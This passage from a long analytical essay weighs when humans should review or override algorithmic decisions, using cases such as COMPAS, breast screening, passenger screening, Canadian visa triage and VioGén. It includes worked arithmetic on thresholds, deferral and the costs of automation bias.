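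Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, that he hadn't received an individualized sentence, and that the tool improperly took account of sex. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It held that a judge could consider the score as long as it wasn't the deciding factor. The court required that sentencing courts receive a written explanation of the tool's possible shortcomings, because some studies had raised the question of whether it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk. It also expected judges to use their discretion and disregard scores that didn't fit the other evidence.

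Cutts calls this an unhappy compromise. If the doubts about COMPAS are justified, a general warning doesn't help a judge work out whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. If the doubts are unfounded, a judge who marks the score down replaces a better prediction with a worse one.

The argument covers predictions, but most decisions involve more than a prediction. Cutts discusses TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA from several people. A jury shouldn't adjust the program's estimate of a match by intuition, but it still has to decide whether the defendant is guilty, and it can take the program's error rate into account. Similarly, a doctor could accept a program's estimate that a frail woman has cancer and still decide with her that a biopsy would do more harm than good.

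The dilemma also leaves out the difficult case of a tool that makes fewer errors overall but concentrates them on one group. Huq notes that the common measures of false positives can't all be equal across groups at once. He adds that going back to a more error-prone human doesn't solve the problem, because humans can spread their errors just as unfairly. Somebody has to decide which imbalance is tolerable, and they can't decide that by counting errors.

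### Cases where the human may be better

One objection is that the dilemma compares averages, and a human who is worse on average might still be better in certain recognisable cases. Suppose a model and an officer judge the same 1,000 travellers. They agree about 800 and disagree about 200, where the model is right about 120 and the officer about 80. If the officer always made the final decision, there would be 40 more mistakes than if the model did. But suppose that 20 of the disagreements involve something like a broken leg, and the officer is right about 18 of them. If she overrode the model only in those 20 cases, she would prevent 18 mistakes and add 2, and the combination would make fewer mistakes than either judge alone.

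So a tool can be better than the human and still benefit from a few overrides. Cutts's dilemma doesn't rule that out.

The reply is that somebody has to pick out the 20 cases. If people can describe them in advance, the policy-maker can send them to a human automatically or add the missing fact to the model, and nobody needs a general power to override. Under Jia and colleagues' proposal for bowel biopsies, for example, samples that the program can't handle reliably go to a human. If people can't describe the cases in advance, the officer has to recognise them as they arise, and she may feel just as sure about many of the other 180.

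Grove and Meehl point out that a human and a formula are equally accurate when they agree. If humans were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would therefore be more accurate overall. Studies show that they rarely are, so their disagreements must tend to be mistakes. Grove and Meehl think people don't notice this because they remember the errors that overriding the formula would have prevented and forget the ones it would have caused.

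But Grove and Meehl concede that this doesn't show that deliberate overrides are mistaken. Many disagreements arise because people weigh the same facts inconsistently, and those errors could hide a few good overrides. If so, telling people never to override could make their decisions less accurate. Grove and Meehl advised permitting overrides but setting a high bar. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this, though later experiments with reviewers who see a model's output bear on it more directly.

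The reply works well for exceptions that someone can write down in advance, but the best reason for wanting a human is to handle facts that nobody foresaw. A supporter of accuracy should probably let humans override predictions only in those cases, and track how often the overrides are right.

### Predicting a tumour and predicting a crime

Cutts thinks accuracy is enough for some predictions but not all. It is enough for predictions about facts other than the person's own future conduct, such as whether a treatment will work. A prediction that a woman has a tumour is also of this kind. An institution can run the tool on many cases with known outcomes and check how often it is wrong, and about whom. Nobody has to know how the tool works or why it flagged this woman.

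Predictions about what someone will do must also rest only on things the person has done, and the person must have had a fair chance to discover that those actions could have this result. Cutts takes the idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who imagines city officials moving hazardous waste that would otherwise poison the water supply. Moving it releases some chemicals into the air, so the officials may go ahead only if they fence off the site and warn people to stay away. Likewise, an institution that burdens some people to protect others should, where possible, let the people it burdens avoid this by choosing differently.

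COMPAS fails these conditions. Its fuller assessment takes account of whether a defendant's parents separated, how he did at school and who his friends are. He chose his friends, but he could hardly have known that the choice might lengthen a prison sentence. The Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-item questionnaire for predicting which patients will misuse painkillers, has a similar problem. It counts a family history of substance abuse and, for female patients only, sexual abuse in childhood. It was intended to identify patients who needed closer observation, but some doctors have used it to refuse or withdraw treatment. A woman in severe pain can't change the fact that she was abused as a child, however well that predicts misuse. Here too, Cutts wants officials to give such a score no weight at all, rather than subject it to human review.

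An institution can check for this without seeing the program's code by changing one input at a time and noting whether the prediction changes. The conditions would apply to human predictions too, since Wisconsin officials may consider a defendant's education and hygiene whether or not they use a computer.

Passenger screening would have trouble meeting these conditions. The man flying to the funeral bought his ticket late and paid in cash, so the match is based on his own actions. But if the agency kept its criteria secret, he could not have known that paying in cash could make him miss his flight.

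The distinction between predicting facts and predicting conduct is also hard to justify. An agency could avoid the stricter conditions by predicting whether the man's bag contains drugs rather than whether he will smuggle any, and he would still miss his flight. A better reason to treat the mammogram differently may be that a recall is meant mainly to benefit the woman herself, while a search is meant mainly to benefit other people.

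### Huq's case against a general right

Huq argues that the law should not give everyone a right to a human decision. He examines four possible grounds for such a general right and concludes that none supports it: overall accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual treatment, and the wider effects on society.

The case of Catherine Taylor seems to offer the strongest support for the right. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq thinks the story is a misleading argument for giving everyone access to such a person, because it features one error that review corrected and leaves out the correct decisions that review would reverse. He borrows the term "undue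 process" for a safeguard that harms the people it is meant to protect more than it helps them.

Huq's main example is federal sentencing in the United States. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. This is good evidence that discretion can make similar cases turn out differently, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because a sentence isn't a prediction that can turn out true or false. He also cites research in which probation officers' overrides made risk predictions less accurate.

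A more modest right would cover only people who receive an unfavourable decision. Huq objects that who appeals will depend more on wealth and education than on the strength of their case, that reviewers will struggle to tell true stories from false ones, and that reversing a correct flag can harm somebody else. The first objection doesn't apply to European passenger screening, where review doesn't depend on anyone complaining, but the other two do.

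Huq would rather fix the system for everyone than correct individual cases, which he thinks can delay that fix. But a later fix does little for a man at the airport today. An agency may also learn from cases like his which fact its model lacks, and Huq accepts that individual reviews might help to diagnose wider faults.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. People could enforce this right in court. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He leaves most of the details to later work. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees that the existing right has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity, but wants the law to foster human agency by involving people "before, after, and above the loop", with less emphasis on the person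 inside it.

### What the view has to assume

Comparing two judges' accuracy requires finding out afterwards who was right, which a breast screening programme can do but a border agency may not be able to. Huq himself excludes machine decisions where there is too little past data, where there is nothing suitable to measure, or where the decision involves a moral question.

Someone also has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. In a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, psychiatrists were slightly better than a simple tally of 21 facts at predicting who would succeed on parole, and much worse at predicting who would fail. The better judge depended on which error the parole board cared about more. In the earlier example, a system flags 90 real threats and about 10,000 harmless travellers. An officer who dismissed 95% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones would spare about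 9,500 people and let nine more threats through. She would make far fewer mistakes than the system alone, but an agency might still reasonably prefer the system.

The predicted outcome must also be the right one. Sarbin recognised that grades are an imperfect measure of academic achievement. Tools that predict reoffending have a worse problem, because they learn from arrests and convictions, which are a poor guide to who commits crimes. A model could predict arrests better than any judge partly because its data reflect where police patrol.

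Finally, conditions must stay much as they were when someone tested the tool. Cutts gives the example of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Most studies behind the formulas for setting its dose involved groups that were more than 95% white European, and the formulas give Black patients too little. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic with doubts about a borrowed formula should use it and count the hits and misses over a few hundred cases. That works for common outcomes, but 500 women at a breast screening clinic would include only about four with cancer, and 500 air passengers would almost certainly include no terrorists. Smugglers, unlike tumours, also respond to screening. Once they learn that cash tickets attract attention, they can pay by card, and a formula that was more accurate than the officers last year might then be less accurate than they are.

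## The view that humans should control the rules instead of the cases

When smugglers switch from cash to cards, somebody has to notice that the screening criteria no longer work and change them. An officer who reviews one match at a time is badly placed to do this. Some people conclude that it matters most for humans to control the rules, such as the target and the threshold. In the purest version of this view, the system applies the rules to everyone and nobody overrides it in individual cases.

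Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the most detailed argument for shifting human authority from individual cases to the rules, although he doesn't argue for a complete shift.

### Two flaws in 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial American tools for predicting crime or child neglect. He sorted them by what they expect of the human:

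- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Twelve of these give people a right to have a human look at the decision afterwards.
- Fourteen stress the reviewer's discretion. All ten documents about the American tools are in this group, and so is Canada's directive.
- Seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of them defines the word precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree with the tool, understand how it works and weigh everything else that is relevant.

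The first flaw Green sees is that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expects. He reads most of the research as showing that reviewers accept bad advice and reject good advice. American judges, for example, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But he also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

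He also argues that the task makes little sense, because an agency adopts a tool that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to catch the tool's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This argument is less convincing when an officer can add a fact that the tool lacks, for example by phoning a funeral home.

The second flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad tool and harder to blame the people who chose it. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers get. The service has praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when criticized, it has called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff review. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he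 had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green puts more of the blame on the chief and the companies that supplied the system, and thinks only a ban on police facial recognition would prevent such harms.

A tool that is wrong 96% of the time may still be useful if a match leads only to a check on whether the man was in the city that day. In Detroit, a match led to an arrest, so Green seems right that the people who set the rules for using the system bore much of the responsibility. The error rate alone doesn't show that a ban was the only remedy, but better checking wouldn't answer Green's other objections, including that the system was used almost exclusively on Black suspects.

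### What happens when a threshold moves

The programme described earlier screens 100,000 women, of whom 800 have breast cancer. If the health board lowers the threshold, sensitivity rises from 80% to 85% and specificity falls from 98.5% to 97%.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 640 | 680 |
| Cancers missed | 160 | 120 |
| Healthy women flagged | 1,488 | 2,976 |
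| Total flags | 2,128 | 3,656 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 19% |

The radiologists who review the flags can still dismiss any of them. But the system now flags 1,528 women it would have cleared before, including about 37 healthy women for each extra woman with cancer. A radiologist who reviews a twentieth of the flags can correct mistakes only in that twentieth, while the board's decision affected all 100,000 women. As a programme grows, its threshold covers more people, but a radiologist can still read only a limited number of mammograms.

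The decision also changed the reviewers' work. If they have 200 hours for all the flags, the time for each one falls from nearly six minutes to just over three. They keep their formal authority but can exercise it less effectively.

A reviewer may also be unable to tell that a threshold is wrong. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) discusses the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool that informs decisions about whom to detain before trial. Its developers built it using 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. A judge considering one high-scoring defendant would struggle to see this, because the problem only shows up across many cases.

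Even with an accurate model, a policy-maker must decide whose interests count for more. The same paper examines a proposal by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues to use predicted deaths to decide which older Americans should get hip and knee replacements. They estimated that giving the riskiest 10% of these operations to healthier patients would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would soon die. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, or nearly four for each futile operation avoided. A surgeon can argue for one patient, but the policy-maker has to decide for the whole programme whether nearly four people should wait in pain to prevent one futile operation.

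### From officials to system designers

In practice, whoever builds the system may hold much of this power. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this shift in power in two Dutch agencies.

Officials who awarded student grants once had enormous discretion. They phoned students to ask how they were getting on, and might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Then computers took over one step after another. By the early 1980s, officials were formally responsible for each grant but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person looked at an application only if the student formally objected.

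Speeding fines changed faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could hear the case if the driver still refused to pay. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a central office automatically sent a fixed fine. A person looked at the case only if the driver appealed.

Bovens and Zouridis think that discretion moved to the system designers, who had to decide what vague legal terms meant and which databases to connect. The designers could get the law wrong. An administrative court, for example, rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student finance system. Politicians approved the budgets and the amended regulations, but never openly debated whether they wanted this kind of agency.

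The change had real benefits, since decisions no longer depended on things like whether an official saw someone arrive by car. People who want humans to control only the rules can fairly claim that equal treatment requires this. But Bovens and Zouridis wrote about large agencies that applied detailed legal rules to routine cases. They left open whether policing or nursing would change in the same way, though *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) later extended the idea to organisations that use data science.

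Control over the rules is harder to keep when a model learns from data. A minister can read the rules for student grants and object to one of them. With a learned model, the designers choose the target and the data, and training determines how the model combines thousands of details. The minister can still approve the target and the threshold, but may have little idea what rules she has approved for combining those details.

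### Written reasons and public approval

Green would require an agency to justify each algorithm in writing and then obtain approval before using it for important decisions. He doesn't want agencies to let algorithms run without human reviewers, and he also opposes banning all government algorithms.

The agency must first show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as a violation of fundamental rights that greater accuracy wouldn't fix. It must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how much the tool can be trusted. A trustworthy tool has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the specific task, predicts something that people can measure properly, and is open to inspection, including its code and training data. The tests should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

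If the tool is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the tool can do most or all of the deciding. If the tool is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, humans should decide without it. In mixed cases, humans decide by default, and the tool may help only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions. Green's proposal therefore keeps human reviewers in many cases, but requires the agency to prove that they can do the job. The agency would test the arrangement with ordinary people and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it after adoption, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

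A mammography program might pass these tests, since biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of its mistakes. A program that scored travellers for terrorism risk probably wouldn't, because an agency can rarely find out whom it wrongly cleared. Green would then leave the decision to humans. But nobody can carefully read ten million booking records, so the agency would have to give up that kind of screening or choose people some other way.

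In the second stage, the agency publishes its reasons, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the tool. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains its response. This procedure is a weaker check because the agency still makes the final rule.

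Diane Hoffmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, proposes a similar test for health agencies in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* (August 2026). She objects that existing federal impact assessments take it for granted that an agency will use AI and only try to reduce the risks. Her test would make the agency decide first whether to use it at all, by examining five things:

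1. Who the decision may affect, and what harms or rights are at stake.
2. What kind of decision it is, including the procedures it requires and the value judgments it involves.
3. What the technology can do, and how it tends to fail.
4. What role humans will have, and whether the law allows that division of authority.
5. Which legal limits apply, such as due process and civil rights.

If the agency decides that the benefits of a high-impact use outweigh the risks, Hoffmann wants it to seek public comment. She doesn't give the public a veto, and her summary of the test doesn't explain how to weigh one factor against another. An agency that wanted a tool could probably answer all five questions in its favour. Green's requirement for outside approval would be harder to satisfy that way, at least if the approving body is willing to refuse.

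### Tools that a signature can't justify

Some critics think certain predictive tools are unacceptable whether a human reviewer or a council has authority over them. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model predicting which applicants will have accidents. Accidents fall at first, but the model favours applicants from wealthy neighbourhoods, so families move to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who fail can't find out why. Having a clerk sign each refusal would not solve any of these problems.

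Their target is what they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts an individual's future and somebody uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight important ones, including COMPAS and the Allegheny County tool. They then looked for seven flaws in each:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
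- The model predicts a poor substitute for what people care about, such as arrests in place of crimes.
- The people it learned from differ from those it judges.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Its errors fall unequally on different groups.
- People can't effectively contest the results.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every application. They conclude that such tools are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the developer or agency must justify a tool before using it, and critics don't have to prove it harmful.

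This is a presumption rather than a ban. Wang and colleagues have little objection to a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday. They want stricter justification when a government makes the decision, when the decision imposes a serious burden, and when people can't go elsewhere. A border agency that used machine learning to score travellers would meet all three conditions. The European system probably falls outside their definition because it uses preset criteria, and a mammography program may too because it looks mainly for cancer that is already there.

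Human judgment has several of the same flaws, which weakens the argument. Parole boards also find it hard to predict crime, and people also tell them what they want to hear. A tool could have all seven flaws and still be better than the officials it replaced. Wang and colleagues accept that the alternatives matter, and suggest some that don't rely on expert judgment either, such as partial lotteries and simple categories. American states rationed early COVID-19 vaccines by category, giving priority to groups such as older people and health workers. People could understand those rules and argue about, for example, whether health workers deserved priority for the risks they had taken.

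In the earlier example, a lottery at the border would find one real threat per 100,000 searches, compared with one in about 112 searches of flagged travellers. The agency would have to search roughly 900 times as many people to find each threat. But random selection wouldn't single out any group, and smugglers couldn't avoid it by changing how they paid.

### Slow reviews and secret rules

Public review takes time, and people can die during the delay. If the breast screening programme sees 100,000 women a year, six months of debate about the lower threshold would leave unflagged about 20 cancers that the lower threshold would have caught. Smugglers might change their methods again before a border agency finished its consultation.

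An elected body could approve limits in advance and let the agency adjust the threshold within them, as long as the agency reported each change. It could also approve a system in stages, much as officials opened vaccination to the first groups while people were still debating who should come next. These arrangements work for ordinary adjustments, but an epidemic may require a decision on a forecast within days.

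Secrecy is a harder problem. Bovens and Zouridis want agencies to publish their decision rules online, which makes more sense for student grants, where the rules usually tell students what they are entitled to, than for criteria meant to catch smugglers. Green counts openness as part of trustworthiness, so a secret tool would do badly on his test, and he might accept that result.

A less drastic answer is to let judges or a parliamentary committee inspect the criteria in private, and to publish results such as how many people the system flagged and how many flags were right. The public would have to trust the inspectors, but inspectors who could see the criteria and thousands of results would have a better chance of finding a bad rule than an officer who sees one match at a time.

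### Appeals after the event

Even a good, openly approved rule would flag the man flying to his father's funeral. The Dutch speeding system made similar mistakes. A driver who proved that a traffic sign was missing could once get the fine reduced, but the new law didn't allow it. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when its result is plainly unjust, and a guarantee that staff will assess anyone's individual situation on request. They also suggest panels of users who can tell the designers about recurring problems.

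Relying on appeals can be a better use of reviewers' time than checking every flag in advance. The travellers' system produced about 10,100 flags. With 1,000 hours of staff time, reviewers could spend about six minutes checking each flag in advance. If they reviewed only objections, and one flagged traveller in 20 objected, they could spend about two hours on each. They would also hear from the person who knows most about the case.

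Green is sceptical of appeals because people must first suffer the harm and then ask for help, which many don't know how to do. Wang and colleagues add that a proper appeal requires an explanation, access to the data and staff who can correct mistakes, all of which reduce the savings from automation. None of the eight applications they examined seemed to provide enough of these safeguards. They blame a similar lack for a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud.

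Patients in an American lawsuit allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an AI program to deny them necessary care, and that nine out of ten appealed denials were reversed, according to Hoffmann. If so, appeals worked very well for those who made them. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than 90%, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, but some people who didn't appeal probably had strong cases too.

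An agency could make appeals free and easy, and suspend the penalty until somebody has heard the case. That would work well for a fine, but a traveller needs an answer before his plane leaves. An officer who hears his objection at the gate does almost the same job as one who reviews his case in advance. The main difference is that the officer at the gate sees only the people who object.

Appeals also don't help a woman whom a program has wrongly cleared, since she has no reason to object. The people who write the rules would have to look for such mistakes themselves, for example by having radiologists read a random sample of cleared mammograms. At the old threshold, a sample of 5,000 would contain about eight missed cancers. That is too few to judge a small change in the threshold, but it might be enough to show that the program was missing far more cancers than its developers had claimed.

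## The view that authority should depend on the kind of decision

People who hold the fourth view start from the differences between decisions. For example, a flagged traveller can appeal, while a wrongly cleared patient has no reason to. They would let a machine decide alone where its mistakes do little harm or where a person would do no better, and give a human the final say on the rest. Sorting decisions into these two groups is difficult and requires some arithmetic.

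### One-way rules

The simplest version is one-directional authority, in which a system may clear people by itself but only a human may impose a burden. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, handles visas this way. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, none of its automated systems can refuse an application or recommend refusal. The department has used predictive models to sort visitor visa applications from China and India since 2018, and from all other countries since 2022. The models can approve the eligibility part of a straightforward application. Officers assess the rest, and are trained not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Under *Creation of the application file and examination of the application*, a chapter of the EU's rules for its planned travel permit, applicants whose details produce no matches would also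 get the permit automatically. Rowland (2026) reports in *ETIAS* that the permit is unlikely to launch this year.

The rule appeals to people who think an agency owes reasons to anyone it burdens, and it gives officers more time for harder cases. But nobody catches a wrong clearance, which in medicine harms the patient who was cleared.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. If only the scans that an AI program rated as high-risk had gone on to a radiologist, radiologists would have read about 70% less, and the screening programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it had found.

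The reverse rule lets a human add people to the flagged group but not remove them. It makes sense when a flag mostly brings help, or when missing someone would be a disaster. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence against women who have reported abuse. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that officers occasionally check discreetly on women with the lowest scores and give those with the highest an alarm button. Officers can raise a score by hand if they think it understates the danger. Neither AlgorithmWatch nor The Markup's *police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) mentions a power to lower it.

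Officers seldom change the automatic score. A 2014 study found that they kept it in 95% of cases, and a later report by the auditing group Eticas, which had limited data, gave the same figure. The scores may have been right most of the time. But a woman whose score is too low depends entirely on an officer to raise it.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

Under deferral, the model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the uncertain ones to a human. *MPD²-Router* (2026) relates this to the older "reject option", in which a model gives no answer when unsure. Newer methods also consider how well the human performs. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Mozannar and Sontag with formulating this in 2020 as a single problem, in which a system learns to predict and to defer at the same time.

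The human's ability matters because a case that is hard for the program can also be hard for people. Suppose a program is right about 60 of 100 blurry scans, and radiologists would be right about 55 of them. Passing those scans to the radiologists would take staff time and add five mistakes. But it could be worth passing on scans that the program gets right 90% of the time if radiologists get them right 98% of the time.

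A system called CoDoC uses an AI program's answer when the program is confident and leaves the case to clinicians when it isn't. *MPD²-Router* credits it with showing that deferral can improve accuracy and reduce workload in screening. Jia and colleagues object that this approach treats all decisions as equally important and that it relies on neural networks, which are often confident when they are wrong.

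Their plan for bowel biopsies adds a check from outside the program. The program would report a sample as normal by itself only if it was confident and the doctor who took the sample had also seen nothing abnormal in the bowel. If the two conflicted, a pathologist would examine the sample. A transplant patient's sample would go straight to a pathologist if doctors suspected a rare complication that the program can't recognise. This seems a better safeguard than a higher confidence cut-off, because the program may be just as confident when it misreads a slide.

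Accurate confidence scores aren't always enough to show whether a program or a person should decide when they disagree. Suppose that, over thousands of scans, a program is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and a radiologist is right 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. If the program's few mistakes are concentrated in the scans on which they disagree, the radiologist will usually be right about those scans. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that predictions alone can't in general show where each party has the advantage, unless one of them is completely certain. Finding out where each has the advantage otherwise requires studying how both perform on particular kinds of case.

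In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used chest X-rays that several human readers had already interpreted. They trained a separate program to choose one of three options for each X-ray: let the AI model decide, give the case to a human, or give it to a human along with the model's advice. This combination did better than humans alone, the model alone, humans who always had advice, and a system with only the first two options. The result is promising, but it comes from stored X-rays, and readers may behave differently once they know that a program sends them only certain cases.

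Deferral also changes the work left to pathologists. Jia and colleagues point out that pathologists deal fastest with the normal samples a program could clear, so removing a third of the samples would remove less than a third of the work. Trainees learn on easy cases and might see too few of them. Pathologists who rarely saw a normal bowel might also come to expect disease and diagnose it too often.

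### When a flag is worth acting on

To choose between these arrangements, an agency needs to know how bad each kind of mistake is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) works out which decisions follow once someone has put a number on how bad each mistake is.

Let p be the probability that a person is a real case. C_false is the cost of a false alarm, C_miss is the cost of a miss, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the agency acts, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it clears the person, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

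(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss). So the agency should act when:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and the agency should act even on people who are very probably harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank sensibly blocks a large card payment even though it is most likely genuine.

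The health board's lower threshold flagged about 37 more healthy women for each extra woman with cancer. By this rule, the change is worth making only if a missed cancer is more than about 37 times as bad as a needless recall. Many people would say it is, but the board has to decide.

Elkan warns that people often measure the two costs from different baselines. A woman with cancer who is recalled also goes through the waiting and the biopsy. C_miss should therefore be the harm of a late diagnosis minus the harm of the recall that a woman avoids when her cancer is missed.

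The probability also has to reflect how common cancer is among the women being screened. Developers often train a program on images in which cancer is far more common than in real life. Suppose half of the training images show cancer, and the program gives a woman a 90% chance of having it, or odds of 9 to 1. In a screening programme where 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, the odds before anyone looks at her scan are 8 to 992 rather than even. Multiplying 9 by 8/992 gives odds of about 0.07 to 1, or a probability of just under 7%. This correction, which Elkan proves in a more general form, assumes that tumours look the same in both groups, and that healthy breasts do too. If the health board's threshold were 10%, it would recall her based on the uncorrected score but not the corrected one.

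### What a review is worth

The same costs can show whether to have a human check the model's output. When the reviewer agrees with the model, the check changes nothing. When she disagrees, she either corrects an error or makes a new one. So:

value of review = (errors corrected × cost of each) − (correct outputs overturned × cost of each) − cost of staff and delay

When a human reviewer overrules an AI's flag, she either corrects a false alarm or causes a miss. When she overrules a clearance, she either corrects a miss or causes a false alarm.

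Suppose a system screens 100,000 people, flags 1,000 and clears 99,000. It is wrong about 900 of the people it flags and 20 of the people it clears. A reviewer who checks the flags clears 720 of the 900 people flagged by mistake, but also 10 of the 100 flagged correctly. A reviewer who checks the clearances finds 6 of the 20 people cleared by mistake, but wrongly flags about 495 of those cleared correctly.

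| | Reviewing flags | Reviewing clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to review | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 900 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 720 people spared | 6 cases found |
| Correct outputs overturned | 10 cases lost | about 495 people wrongly flagged |
| Worth it before staff costs if a miss costs | less than 72 false alarms | more than about 82 false alarms |

The break-even points are 72 (720 divided by 10) and 82.5 (495 divided by 6). If a miss is less than 72 times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should review flags and let clearances stand, which is Canada's rule for visas. If a miss is more than 82.5 times as bad, the agency should review clearances and let flags stand. Between those figures, it should review neither.

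This is the threshold rule again. The reviewer dismissed 730 flags, and 10 of those people (1.4%) were real cases. If one miss is as bad as 72 false alarms, 1.4% is exactly the probability of being a real case above which a person should not be cleared.

The gap between 72 and 82 depends on these invented numbers. With a more careful reviewer who lost only 5 true cases, reviewing flags would be worthwhile until a miss was 144 times as bad as a false alarm. The agency should then review everything if a miss was between about 82 and 144 times as bad.

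Staff costs matter much more for clearances, because there are 99 times as many clearances as flags. If each review counts for a hundredth as much as a false alarm, the limit for flags only falls from 72 to 71. But a miss would have to be nearly 250 times as bad as a false alarm before it was worth checking the clearances. This is probably the main practical reason agencies that screen millions of people check only the flags, though the Swedish mammography trial had a radiologist read every examination.

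The answer can also depend on what a flag leads to. If it leads to ten minutes at a desk, a missed smuggler may well be worse than several hundred false alarms, and officers shouldn't dismiss flags without checking them. A false alarm does much more harm when it leads to a night in a cell, so fewer of them would outweigh a missed smuggler, and a human review before the arrest becomes easier to justify.

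### A reviewer who leans on the model

All of this assumes an attentive reviewer. Suppose automation bias halves the number of errors she corrects but doesn't reduce the number she makes. When she reviews flags, she now spares 360 people instead of 720 and still wrongly clears 10 real cases, so the review is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than 36 false alarms. When she reviews clearances, she finds 3 cases instead of 6 and still wrongly flags about 495 people, so the review is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than about 165 false alarms. Neither review is worthwhile if a miss does as much harm as 36 to 165 false alarms, compared with 72 to 82 when the reviewer is attentive.

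If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the attentive reviewer of flags has the same net benefit as preventing 220 false alarms (720 minus 500), before staff costs. The biased reviewer does as much net harm as adding 140 false alarms (360 minus 500). The agency would do better without her, although the 360 errors she catches would make her look useful in an annual report.

In a milder form of bias, she might approve half of the flags unread. She would then spare 360 people and lose only 5 real cases. The break-even point would stay at 72, and the review would bring half the benefit for half the reading. An agency therefore needs to know both how many errors its reviewers miss and how many they introduce. It can't learn either from how often reviewers agree with the model, such as the 95% rate in Spain.

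In Canada, critics say the bias runs against applicants. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes an immigration lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who argues that officers tend to look for reasons to refuse a file once a system has marked it as high-risk. She also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. Lawyers mostly see the cases that went badly, so her account is weak evidence of how often this happens, but two minutes gives officers little time to question a label. The department has tried to prevent the problem by not showing the results of its fraud-pattern tool directly to the officers who decide applications. This should help, as long as officers can't guess from the extra checks on a file that it was marked.

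### Overrides as a limited budget

The value-of-review formula treats each case separately, but an officer who spends an hour on one traveller can't spend it on another. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model discretion as a limited supply of overrides. A caseworker sees cases one after another and follows a standard rule, which she can override only a fixed number of times. She should use an override only when the gain is larger than the value of keeping it for a later case.

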